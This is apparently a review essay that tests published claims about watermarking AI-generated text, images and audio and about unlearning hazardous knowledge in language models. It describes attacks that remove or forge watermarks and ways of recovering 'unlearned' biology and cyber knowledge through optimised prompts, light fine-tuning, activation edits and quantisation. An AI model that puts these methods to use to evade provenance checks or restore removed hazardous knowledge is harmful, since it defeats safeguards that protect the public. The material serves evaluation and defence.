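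*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that detection by z-score flags more unmarked text than the theory predicts. One reason is that the formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve. In the 36-token example, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the normal curve to put the probability of such a result by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion. An exact binomial calculation gives about 5 in 100 billion, nearly 800 times as much. Both probabilities are negligible, but the same kind of error near the detection threshold would matter if a university ran the detector on every essay.

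### Why a stronger mark changes the text more

Adding δ to a green token's score multiplies its odds relative to red tokens by e^δ. The middle columns of this table apply that rule to a choice between one green and one red word. The last column gives the detection rates Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured on texts of about 200 tokens, with γ at 0.5 and a threshold of 4.

| Bias δ | Chance of the green word if it started at 50% | Chance of the green word if it started at 1% | Marked texts detected |
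|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 3% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% | 99.6% |

At δ = 2, the bias mostly affects choices between words that were about equally suitable. At δ = 5, it usually replaces an almost certain word with one that was a hundred times less likely before the bias, yet the share of texts detected rises by only 1.2 percentage points. *WaterJudge* (2024) likewise treats the bias and the size of the green list as the two settings that govern the trade-off between quality and detection.

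The watermark is weakest in predictable text, where the model has few plausible next words. Most of the undetected texts were of this kind, such as near-copies of memorised articles. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the most predictable quarter of about 500 texts, the detector found the watermark in all the others at δ = 2.

They described the effect on quality as negligible, but they measured it mainly by perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts a text) and on continuations of news articles. Perplexity doesn't show whether an answer is correct or follows the user's instructions. *WaterBench* (2023) was designed as a broader test, with generation tasks whose answers vary widely in length. It assesses detection and output quality together, which matters because a weak watermark will look harmless if only quality is measured, even if it is hard to detect.

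### What "distortion-free" and "undetectable" promise

Other schemes don't push the model towards any particular words on average. One is SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each token with a tournament. In a single round, the model draws two candidate tokens from its own probabilities. A function that depends on the key and the last four tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

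Suppose the model gives word A a probability of 90% and word B 10%. Three cases are possible:

- The function scores A above B (a quarter of the time). A appears unless both draws are B, so its chance is 99%.
- It scores B above A (a quarter of the time). A appears only if both draws are A, so its chance is 81%.
- The scores are equal (half the time). A's chance stays at 90%.

The average is exactly 90%, so the scheme does not change how often A appears. But the winning words have higher scores than chance would give, and a detector with the key can measure this over a long text. The experiments generally used 30 rounds per token, each with its own scores. With three candidates per match instead of two, A's average chance would drop to 88.2%. SynthID-Text includes a version like this for operators who want a stronger mark and accept some loss of quality.

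Dathathri and colleagues rank several meanings of "distortion-free" from weak to strong. The weakest guarantees that the watermark leaves the distribution of a single token unchanged, averaged over the random numbers. A stronger guarantee covers a whole response, and the strongest covers a series of responses. Stronger guarantees tend to make the watermark harder to detect or require more computation. The version of SynthID-Text in Gemini guarantees an unchanged distribution for one response at a time, by leaving a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already occurred in the same response. Multiple responses still lose some variety, so a user who asks for ten different story ideas may get ideas that are more alike. Tests that rate one answer at a time can't detect this loss.

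Undetectability is a stronger guarantee, under which nobody without the key can tell marked output from unmarked output with any feasible amount of computing. It relies on the assumptions that the key stays secret, that the keyed function is indistinguishable from a random one, and that the text is unpredictable enough to hide a signal in.

A watermark can be detectable even if it leaves a model's word probabilities unchanged on average. The average is taken over many keys, but a company may use one key for months, and its users see only the probabilities that this key produces. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes tests that exploit this. For green-list marks, the test prompts a model to choose from a small set of words after many different lead-ins. An ordinary model may choose some words more often than others, but the lead-in hardly affects its choices,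 whereas it does affect a marked model's. Tests of this kind detected seven schemes from three families without access to the key.

### Testing the quality claim on 20 million responses

Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on live Gemini traffic. They sent equal random shares of queries to a watermarked and an unwatermarked model and compared user ratings across about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percentage points and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but were well within chance variation.

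The ratings came only from users who chose to give one, so the effective sample was smaller than 20 million, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a coarse measure. In a second, more detailed experiment, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions for grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and showed no significant preference on any of these. Standard benchmarks and perplexity showed no loss either. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the watermark increased the time per token by only 0.57%, from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds.

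The developers ran all these tests, and no one else has yet checked the claim empirically. But unlike most claims in this field, it is backed by a proof that the distribution within a response is unchanged if the keyed function works as assumed. There is no such proof that SynthID-Text is easier to detect than Gumbel sampling, an earlier distortion-free method. The comparison was at least fair to Gumbel sampling, since both methods used the same random-number generator and the same rule for repeated contexts.

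The developers make no similar claim about resistance to attack. They list removal, forgery and theft of the watermark's rules as weaknesses, and note that paraphrasing weakens the watermark.

### The impossibility argument

A proof that a watermark leaves quality unchanged covers the text as it leaves the model. Detection depends on a match between the words and the key, and anyone who later replaces enough words without using the key destroys that match. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on three schemes, including a distortion-free method by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues. The average z-score fell from 3.5 to 0.7 for that method and from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme. On a scale from −1 to 1, a GPT-4 judge preferred the original texts by an average of less than 0.1 in each case, though this average covers only the texts from which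 the watermark was successfully removed.

They also argued that no scheme can do better. A *strong* watermark, in their terms, is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without a significant loss of quality. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a text is at least as good a response to the prompt as the original.
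- The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good response to any other. After a feasible number of changes, the result no longer depends on the starting text.

The attacker makes one change after another and undoes those that lower quality. By the second assumption, the text after enough changes is unrelated to the original and therefore to the secret key. A detector should flag such a text no more often than its false-positive rate. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, the attack succeeds at least 99.9% of the time.

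The attacker can change the text's meaning. A student who wants to cheat, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade. The attacker also doesn't need the watermark's key, the name of the scheme or a model as capable as the watermarked one. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker can't change it into another good one, but the operator can't watermark it either.

Zhang and colleagues expected the assumptions to become more realistic as models improve, because checking a text seems easier than writing one. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. To test the second, that repeated changes eventually remove all trace of the original text, they made up to 1,000 changes to a text and had other models pick which of two originals it came from. The models picked correctly in all 4,555 tests, compared with the 50% expected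 by chance.

The first assumption also did poorly. The best automatic judge had an F1 score of 77.4% for agreement with people, and errors accumulate over hundreds of changes. It may also be impossible to turn one good text into another through small changes that each preserve quality. Turning one good story into a completely different one would probably produce some incoherent mixtures along the way, which the attacker's own quality check would reject.

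Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested three watermarks against seven ways of editing the text. SIR chooses its green list based on the meaning of the preceding text, and Adaptive marks only the places where many words would fit. People reviewed a sample of the texts that had lost their watermark, and the last two columns count only removals that preserved the text's quality.

| Watermark | Removed, average of seven ways | Removed, best way | After review, average | After review, best way |
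|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 24% | 57% | 10% | 23% |
| SIR | 44% | 75% | 17% | 49% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 45% | 4% | 18% |

The overall averages were 26% before review and 10% after. The columns for the best attack matter more for a security claim, because an attacker can choose which attack to use. The highest figure, 49%, is based on only 20 reviewed texts, 13 of which had kept their quality.

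These results show that the theorem's assumptions were far from true for the models and budgets of early 2025, though they do not refute the theorem itself. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make the attack work. Models have improved much since then, so the reported removal rates may be lower than the attack would achieve now.

### Surviving ordinary editing

A weak watermark, which survives only a specified set of changes, can still be useful. Most people who copy a chatbot's answer don't run a removal attack on it. Zhang and colleagues themselves say weak watermarks can keep generated text out of training data, trace an exact copy to its source and make large-scale misuse more expensive.

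Kirchenbauer and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much editing the green-list mark survives. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, their marked 200-token texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a z of 8.4. Suppose an editor who doesn't know the lists changes every fifth token. Each change also alters the list for the next token, so 80 tokens go back to an even chance of being green. The expected green count drops to about 136 and z to about 5.0, still above the threshold of 4. In a 1,000-token text, the same editing would leave z at about 11. But changing every second token removes the whole signal, however long the text is.

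The evidence supports claims that watermarks survive light editing in passages of a few hundred tokens or more, but not claims that they survive thorough rewriting.

### Forgery and its conflict with resistance to removal

A forged watermark could make a chatbot appear to have written a defamatory text. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) formally defines resistance to such forgery. The attacker holds the public detection key and may collect any number of marked items. The scheme is unforgeable if the attacker has almost no chance of getting the detector to accept anything other than the collected items and permitted alterations of them.

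The definition of forgery needs an exception for permitted alterations because a mark that survives editing also survives malicious editing. If someone inserts "not" into a marked sentence, the text may mean the opposite and still pass as the model's own. The definition doesn't count this as forgery, even though someone could be wrongly blamed for the altered sentence.

Choosing how many previous tokens determine the green list also involves a tradeoff between the two kinds of resistance. If only one token determines the list, an attacker can learn the lists by counting which words follow which. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a complete count takes about 50,000², or 2.5 billion, tokens, and a partial count takes far fewer. If four tokens determine the list, a complete count takes about 3 × 10²³ tokens, but light editing does more damage because each changed token also changes the lists for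 the next four. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend using two or three tokens for the basic scheme. They also describe a variant that draws on a longer stretch of text but uses only one earlier token from it at a time, which avoids most of the extra damage.

SynthID-Text uses four, and its developers still list forgery as an open problem. A high detection rate after paraphrasing is therefore no evidence that a watermark resists forgery, and may even be a reason to test whether it does.

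### Thirty-two image watermarks under 34 attacks

Image watermarks come in two types. Post-hoc methods alter a finished image, which can be a photograph. Built-in methods change how a generator makes the image, often by placing a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 post-hoc and 6 built-in methods under 34 attacks, from compression and cropping to programs built to erase watermarks. It used 1,000 source images from each of two collections and processed more than 2.8 million images. Its main measure is the share of marked images that a detector still recognises when it wrongly flags only 1 unmarked image in 10,000. This share can depend heavily on the false-positive rate. Averaged over the attacks, the older method HiDDeN was recognised 82% of the time at a rate of 1 in 10, but only 1% of the time at 1 in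 100 million.

Several recent post-hoc methods improved the balance between quality and robustness. Robust-Wide, PixelSeal, MaskWM and InvisMark each either changed images less than earlier methods with similar robustness or survived more attacks with similar changes. InvisMark was the least visible. StegaStamp, from 2020, was among the most robust but altered images the most, which is the usual trade-off. For StegaStamp and Robust-Wide, 8% to 11% of the hidden bits were decoded incorrectly on average, compared with about 34% for a classical method from 2007 and 50% for random guessing.

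These gains apply mainly to everyday processing. Rotating the image by 30 degrees defeated many methods that coped well with compression. The winning team in the watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS 2024 reported that an even smaller geometric change could erase built-in marks such as Tree-Ring.

Regeneration attacks, in which a generative model redraws the picture and removes most of the watermark signal, did the most damage. Across the 24 post-hoc methods that carry a message, they made 31% to 37% of the bits wrong, depending on the image collection. The redrawn pictures also scored at or near the top on automatic measures of image quality, though some details changed.

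Two built-in methods, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, held up much better under regeneration. Built-in marks were also almost immune to a second watermark added on top. Most post-hoc methods based on neural networks lose their original message if someone applies the same method again, because they have no secret key to tell the two messages apart. But built-in marks can't protect photographs, or pictures made by a generator whose operator doesn't add them.

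Abud and colleagues ran a fixed set of attacks and did not design a new one for each watermark, so their robustness figures are upper limits, like those from AutoAttack for classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protections for visual content, found that developers had tested most of them mainly against static or weakly adaptive attackers. Image size also matters. Average detection was 59% on the smallest images and 72.5% on the largest, so a team can raise its score by testing on larger images.

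### Whether built-in image marks cost quality

Quality results for built-in marks depend on who measured them. The table compares Abud and colleagues' figures with those in Lee and Cho (2026), *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking*. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, so a positive change means worse quality. Detection rates are given at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100.

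| Method | Change in FID, WARP (5,000 images) | Change in FID, Lee and Cho (1,000 images) | Detected after general attacks, Lee and Cho | Detected after editing by two AI tools, Lee and Cho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | −0.09 | −0.32 | 100% | 100% and 98% |
| Stable Signature | −0.20 | −0.24 | 82% | not given |
| RingID | −0.24 | +2.05 | 99.9% | not given |
| Tree-Ring | −0.94 | +1.18 | 70% | 25% and 32% |

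For RingID and Tree-Ring, the two sources disagree about whether the mark makes images worse or better. They used different generators and settings, and FID is unreliable on small samples, so a single FID comparison is weak evidence of "no loss". FID can also disagree with other quality measures. Stable Signature's FID improved slightly in WARP, but its score on an automatic test of single-image quality fell by 4.2% of the test's range, the largest drop of any built-in method.

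Gaussian Shading has the best record. Its developers called it provably lossless, and two other teams found that it barely changed quality and that detection remained high after severe attacks. Lee and Cho's result for Gaussian Shading is more convincing because they have rival methods of their own. The quality claim has held, and the method has so far resisted removal. Its resistance to forgery is less certain. Abud and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Andreas Müller and colleagues on forging watermarks embedded in a diffusion model's starting noise, which is where Gaussian Shading puts its mark.

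Lee and Cho's own method, HSQR, matched Gaussian Shading on most of these tests. It also identified the right key 99.9% of the time under the most severe cropping, compared with 56% for RingID. Other teams have yet to confirm these results.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim for AdvMark, a post-hoc method. In *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, they report that it had the highest image quality of ten methods and better resistance to distortion, regeneration and adversarial attacks. Training a watermark's decoder on attacked images made it more robust but reduced its accuracy on untouched images to 94%, a tax that also affects classifiers. To avoid this, AdvMark mostly leaves the decoder alone and trains the encoder to produce images that are harder to attack, then adjusts each image separately.

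Two features of the test weaken the claim. AdvMark adjusts its images to resist compression and regeneration, which are also among the attacks in the test, and the comparison leaves out InvisMark. AdvMark's images score 37 to 39 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the original, while InvisMark's score about 50 in WARP. The two studies used different images and settings, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on "highest quality". WARP did not include AdvMark, so outsiders have not tested AdvMark's robustness.

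### Adaptive attacks on audio watermarks

*Learning to Evade* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested removal and forgery separately on two audio watermarks, AudioSeal and Timbre, using three collections of speech. Removal makes a marked recording look unmarked. Forgery either puts a false mark on a clean recording (creation) or exchanges one owner's mark for another's (replacement).

A decoder computes a numerical value for each hidden bit before rounding it to 0 or 1, and in genuine marked recordings these values form two clear clusters. Earlier attacks flipped the bits but left values that fit neither cluster, so a simple statistical check could detect the tampering. The new attack is adapted to that check and keeps the values within the normal range. The check then detected fewer than 10% of the replaced and created marks and none of the removals.

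Ding and colleagues designed the check themselves, so the result isn't evidence against another team's claim that a defence was secure. Their attacker also has considerable access, including the decoder's exact values for each bit and the ability to watermark a few recordings. Keeping the decoder private would make this attack harder, but then journalists and platforms could not check recordings themselves.

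## Unlearning that claimed to spare general ability, 2023 to 2026

Unlearning tries to change what a model knows, unlike watermarking, which only marks what it writes. The idea began with privacy. People in some places can ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on that data may still repeat it. Retraining a large language model from scratch without the data costs too much, so researchers try to alter the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on that data.

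Safety researchers later applied unlearning to hazardous knowledge. A model trained to refuse still contains that knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) can bring it out. If unlearning removed the knowledge, a jailbreak couldn't retrieve it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that knowledge about computer attacks helps defenders as well as attackers. Some safety tax may therefore be unavoidable. Developers can also filter hazardous documents out before training, but that doesn't help with existing models.

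### How the main methods work

The developer supplies a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. Most methods then adjust the model's parameters to minimise

forget loss + λ × retain loss

where a larger λ protects general ability more strongly. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, sort twelve methods into three families.

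One family makes the forget set's texts less likely. Its simplest member, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on those texts. It has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model. Gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set as a counterweight. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead weakens its own push as it succeeds. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, give a formula for the strength of this push, which at the simplest setting is proportional to

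new probability of the text / (new probability + original probability)

This fraction starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/100 once the text has become 99 times less likely.

Another family trains the model to refuse, for example by answering "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. The third disrupts the model's internal signals. Its best-known member is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state. RMU minimises

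average over forget tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

h_new is the hidden state at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h_old is the hidden state at the same layer of the untouched original. The direction u is random and fixed, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squared differences. The forget term pushes the hidden states of hazardous text towards a meaningless point with unusually large values, which later layers can't process properly. The retain term keeps the hidden states of harmless text where they were.

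Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and starts at (1, 2). If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8). For a forget token, the loss starts at 5² + 6² = 61, and training lowers it by moving the hidden state towards the target. The loss for a retain token starts at 0, so any change to the hidden state raises it. RMU needs to change only three layers.

### The original claim for RMU

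Li and colleagues tested RMU on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The published version (2024) has 3,668 four-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge closely related to hazardous information without revealing the hazardous information itself. Random guessing would get about 25% right. To measure general ability, the team used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which tests conversational ability.

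| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| with RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| with SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| with SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| with LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| with RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
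| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| with RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU removed more hazardous knowledge than three earlier methods did, and it lowered the MMLU score by 1 point, compared with 7 to 17 points for the others. The Center for AI Safety, which helped build the WMDP test, said in its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark* that an early version of RMU left MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched".

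The evidence that the knowledge was gone was weaker. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read answers from the unlearned model's hidden states, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for a jailbreak on one question from each of two fields. The original Yi-34B gave the answers within 50 steps of the search, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They acknowledged that RMU might hide knowledge more than remove it, because it changes so few layers. They left later fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) out of their threat model, because a company that keeps its model private can apply unlearning just before putting it online.

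### The 2024 re-tests

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) downloaded the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. It scored 29.9% on the biology questions and 57.1% on MMLU, so the published figures replicated. For comparison, they trained one model with NPO and another to refuse with direct preference optimisation (DPO), then attacked all three models.

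| Zephyr-7B | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| Biology questions, no attack | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| With an optimised prompt | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning on ten retain-set texts | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After altering internal signals | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Fine-tuning on ten texts that left out the tested knowledge restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. Ten such texts can't teach a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. RMU had the smallest safety tax, but it was also the easiest to reverse. Fine-tuning on a thousand such texts fully restored the accuracy of all three models.

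Two of these attacks go beyond the original threat model, since users of a private model can't alter its internal signals and may not be able to fine-tune it. The optimised prompt is harder to dismiss. Finding it required access to the model's parameters, but so did the jailbreak search that Li and colleagues had offered as a sign of resilience. Łucki and colleagues warn that the noise RMU adds can make the standard version of that search fail even when the knowledge remains, much as gradient masking had made attacks fail on image classifiers that were still vulnerable.

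The claim therefore failed for anyone who can download the model. On a private model, RMU still makes the knowledge harder to reach. According to Łucki and colleagues, Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland tested RMU and LLMU without access to the models' internals and recovered a moderate amount of the knowledge. Neither re-test covered SCRUB or SSD, so RMU's advantage over those two methods on a private model is untested. The practical danger may also be smaller than the recovered accuracy suggests, because the best prompts did not always restore coherent conversation, and when they did, the model's answers were often wrong.

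An unlearned model can pass one test of its internals and fail another. Łucki and colleagues report that Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2024) extracted about as much knowledge from the hidden states of unlearned models as from those of the originals. RMU passed a similar test, scoring at most 31.8% when answers were read directly from the hidden states, but it failed against every attack in the table.

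### Telling old knowledge from new lessons

When fine-tuning restores an answer, the training data may have taught it again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) designed a test to rule this out. They divided the forgotten facts into groups with as little connection as possible, made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on some groups and tested it on the rest. A model that has lost the remaining facts can't recover them this way. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, put the recovery in that study, which covered RMU among other methods, at over 88%.

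Xiao and colleagues used the same design on Llama-3.1-8B. They retrained the model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. "Years" is a set of questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

| Forgotten subject | Original | After RMU | After retraining on other facts | Share of the loss recovered | MMLU, original and after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% | 65.1% and 52.8% |
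| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% | 65.1% and 45.5% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% | 65.1% and 56.8% |

RMU's tax here was 8 to 20 points instead of 1, likely because the retain sets differed. Xiao and colleagues used texts on the same subjects as the forget set, while Li and colleagues chose general Wikipedia articles after finding that RMU worked better with unrelated text. Less careful tuning of RMU as a baseline could also explain part of the difference.

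In work first released in 2024, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues restored supposedly forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning on benign text. A customer who adapts a model for ordinary work might therefore bring back hazardous knowledge by accident. Fan and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the forget set itself damaged the unlearning more than fine-tuning on mathematics problems or on tasks such as classifying film reviews. NPO withstood the forget-set texts better than RMU, but RMU did better on the multiple-choice test after training on unrelated tasks. A comparison that uses only one kind of data could therefore favour either method.

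### Recovery by rounding

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits to save memory and time. A 4-bit parameter can take only 16 values and an 8-bit parameter 256. Suppose the permitted 4-bit values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so the rounded model is the same as it would be without unlearning. With 8 bits, the permitted values would be about 0.006 apart, and most of the change would survive.

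Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that quantisation can undo unlearning in this way. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested more methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Researchers first teach this material to a model and then try to remove it. The table covers Khan and Sohel's own method and the baselines that had clearly made the model forget the material.

| Method | Forget-set accuracy, full precision | Forget-set accuracy, 4-bit | Retain-set accuracy, full precision |
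|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.6% |
| Gradient difference | 0.8% | 15.1% | 51.0% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| DurableUn-SAF (their own) | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

The model trained with gradient difference had forgotten the most before rounding, but rounding raised its forget-set accuracy about nineteenfold. Retain-set accuracy hardly changed, so rounding had specifically restored the forgotten material. Khan and Sohel's remedy trains the model to forget at 4-bit precision too. The forgetting then survives rounding, but the model can no longer answer questions about anything in the benchmark, so the remedy doesn't reduce the tax.

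The 4-bit recovery depends on how the developer stores the change. Khan and Sohel kept the unlearning in a small add-on to the model and simulated the rounding of that add-on. When they merged the add-on into the main parameters first, the recovery did not appear. Their 8-bit results also look unreliable, because 8-bit rounding is gentler than 4-bit rounding and should not erase knowledge that survives at 4 bits. Forget-set accuracy at 8 bits was 0% for every method, yet models unlearned with NPO and RMU still answered about 60% of the questions correctly at full precision and at 4 bits.

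Fan and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding made little difference to NPO or RMU, while the effect of 4-bit rounding depended on the test. On MUSE Books, which uses text from the Harry Potter series, 4-bit rounding raised NPO's score for forgotten material from 2.1 to 30.3. RMU's fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score on material it should have kept also dropped by more than half, so the rounding had damaged the whole model. On the WMDP biology questions, 4-bit rounding restored no accuracy for either method.

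### Why a gentle change is easy to undo

The retain term penalises any change that affects ordinary text, so training tends to settle on a small edit that blocks access to the knowledge and leaves most of the model unchanged. Such an edit does little harm to general ability, but it also leaves an attacker little to reverse. Łucki and colleagues traced the lost accuracy to 0.9% of the parameters for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for refusal training. Removing those parameters raised accuracy on hazardous questions by at least 10 points for every method.

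Two teams argue that the direction of the edit matters as well as its size. Hidden states vary most along a few dominant directions that many texts share. In Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), *RepSelect*, the dominant directions for hazardous biology correspond to general words such as "virus" and even "the". Training signals are strongest along these directions, so unlearning mostly changes them. So does retraining. Under a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive

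share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k × σ² × T)

where σ² is how much hidden states vary along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. Suppose k × σ² is 0.5 for a dominant direction and 0.005 for a minor one. Ten steps then reverse 99% of the change along the dominant direction but only 5% along the minor one.

If edits along shared directions both disturb ordinary text and are the quickest to reverse, an edit confined to minor directions could do less damage to general ability and last longer. Xiao and colleagues tested this by making their method avoid 32 directions. After retraining, accuracy on cybersecurity questions was 31.6% when the method avoided the dominant directions, 36.9% when it avoided middling ones and 37.6% when it avoided random ones. The same comparison on biology, with eight directions, gave 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. The lower accuracy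 from avoiding dominant directions agrees with the theory, but the differences are modest.

### Tests that measure too little

A model that has lost its knowledge of one subject can get the same score on a multiple-choice test of that subject as a model that can no longer write. Fan and colleagues found that models unlearned with NPO and RMU scored 28% and 27% on the hazardous biology questions, close to chance. They then asked the models to answer in their own words and used another model to judge whether each response contained the right answer. The original model succeeded 70% of the time, the RMU model 16% and the NPO model 2%. The NPO model's low score reflects broken text as well as lost knowledge. In one example, it kept repeating a meaningless string.

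The same weakness affects the measurement of the tax. NPO and its relatives lost much more on following instructions and solving mathematics problems than multiple-choice tests had shown. Of the twelve methods, RMU had the best overall balance between forgetting and general ability. This supports the original claim that RMU does little harm to general ability, and it is more convincing because Fan and some of the other researchers had helped to design two of RMU's rivals. Yet new methods still rely on the narrower multiple-choice tests. In its WMDP evaluation, *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) measures both forgetting and retained ability by accuracy on question-and-answer pairs, using MMLU for retained ability.

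Most MMLU subjects are also far from anything in the forget set, so the average score can hide losses in the few that are close to it. Li and colleagues reported that RMU greatly reduced accuracy on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed material, though college biology and computer science held up. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a fall of 28.5 points in each of two subjects would lower the average by only 1 point.

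The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks first teach a model the material it will later be made to forget. Fan and colleagues found that this training substantially reduced the model's ability to follow instructions before unlearning began, so it is hard to tell whether unlearning caused later losses. Newly taught facts may also be easier to remove permanently than facts learned in the model's original training, which is why Sondej and colleagues avoid both benchmarks.

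Whether unlearning appears to have worked can also depend on the metric. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) compared 20 metrics in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They trained 30 small models with the forget set and 30 without it, then checked how often each metric ranked a model trained with the set as knowing more than one trained without it. ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference answer, was right 72% of the time, and a metric called truth ratio 95%, where chance would give 50%. But when they fine-tuned 150 unlearned models on the forgotten material, truth ratio was among the least stable metrics, with a stability score of 0.23 out of 1.

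Lee and colleagues' own metric ranked first, at 97%, in a comparison they ran themselves on a model with 1 billion parameters. The metric copies hidden states from the unlearned model into the original and checks whether the original can still use them to produce the answer. This detects knowledge that never reaches the output, but it requires a reference model trained without the forget set, which developers of large models rarely have.

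Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, similarly compared 13 metrics for models that handle both images and text. BLEU was the most reliable overall. It also counts matching words, an approach that had done badly in Lee and colleagues' tests, so a metric that works for one kind of model may not suit another. Chen and colleagues also tuned ten unlearning methods under the same rules. Gradient difference, one of the simplest, tied for first place with MIP-Editor, a method specialised for such models. Gradient difference made models forget more but preserved less of their general ability.

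### Newer claims and comparison at equal disruption

Di Gennaro and colleagues claim to reduce the computing cost of unlearning. Their method, MASC, checks during training whether each original next token still dominates its closest alternatives, and stops once few do. If at least a share 1 − α of the T tokens in a text each have a probability of at most ρ, the probability of reproducing the text exactly is at most

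ρ^((1 − α) × T)

With ρ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and 50 tokens, that is about 3 in 100 trillion. The guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases of the same facts or what happens after retraining. On TOFU and MUSE, MASC matched the trade-offs of slower methods in much less time, but these are the developers' own results.

RepSelect addresses a basic problem with earlier comparisons, in which each method removed a different amount of knowledge and did a different amount of damage to general ability. Sondej and colleagues stop every method once it has changed the model's predictions on 128 ordinary Wikipedia passages by a KL divergence of 0.01. For example, shifting the probabilities of two possible next words from 50% each to 57% and 43% would reach this limit. They then retrain each model for ten passes on related material and record the highest probability it gives to the forgotten answers. They tune each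 of five rival methods over 30 trials so that the baselines have a fair chance.

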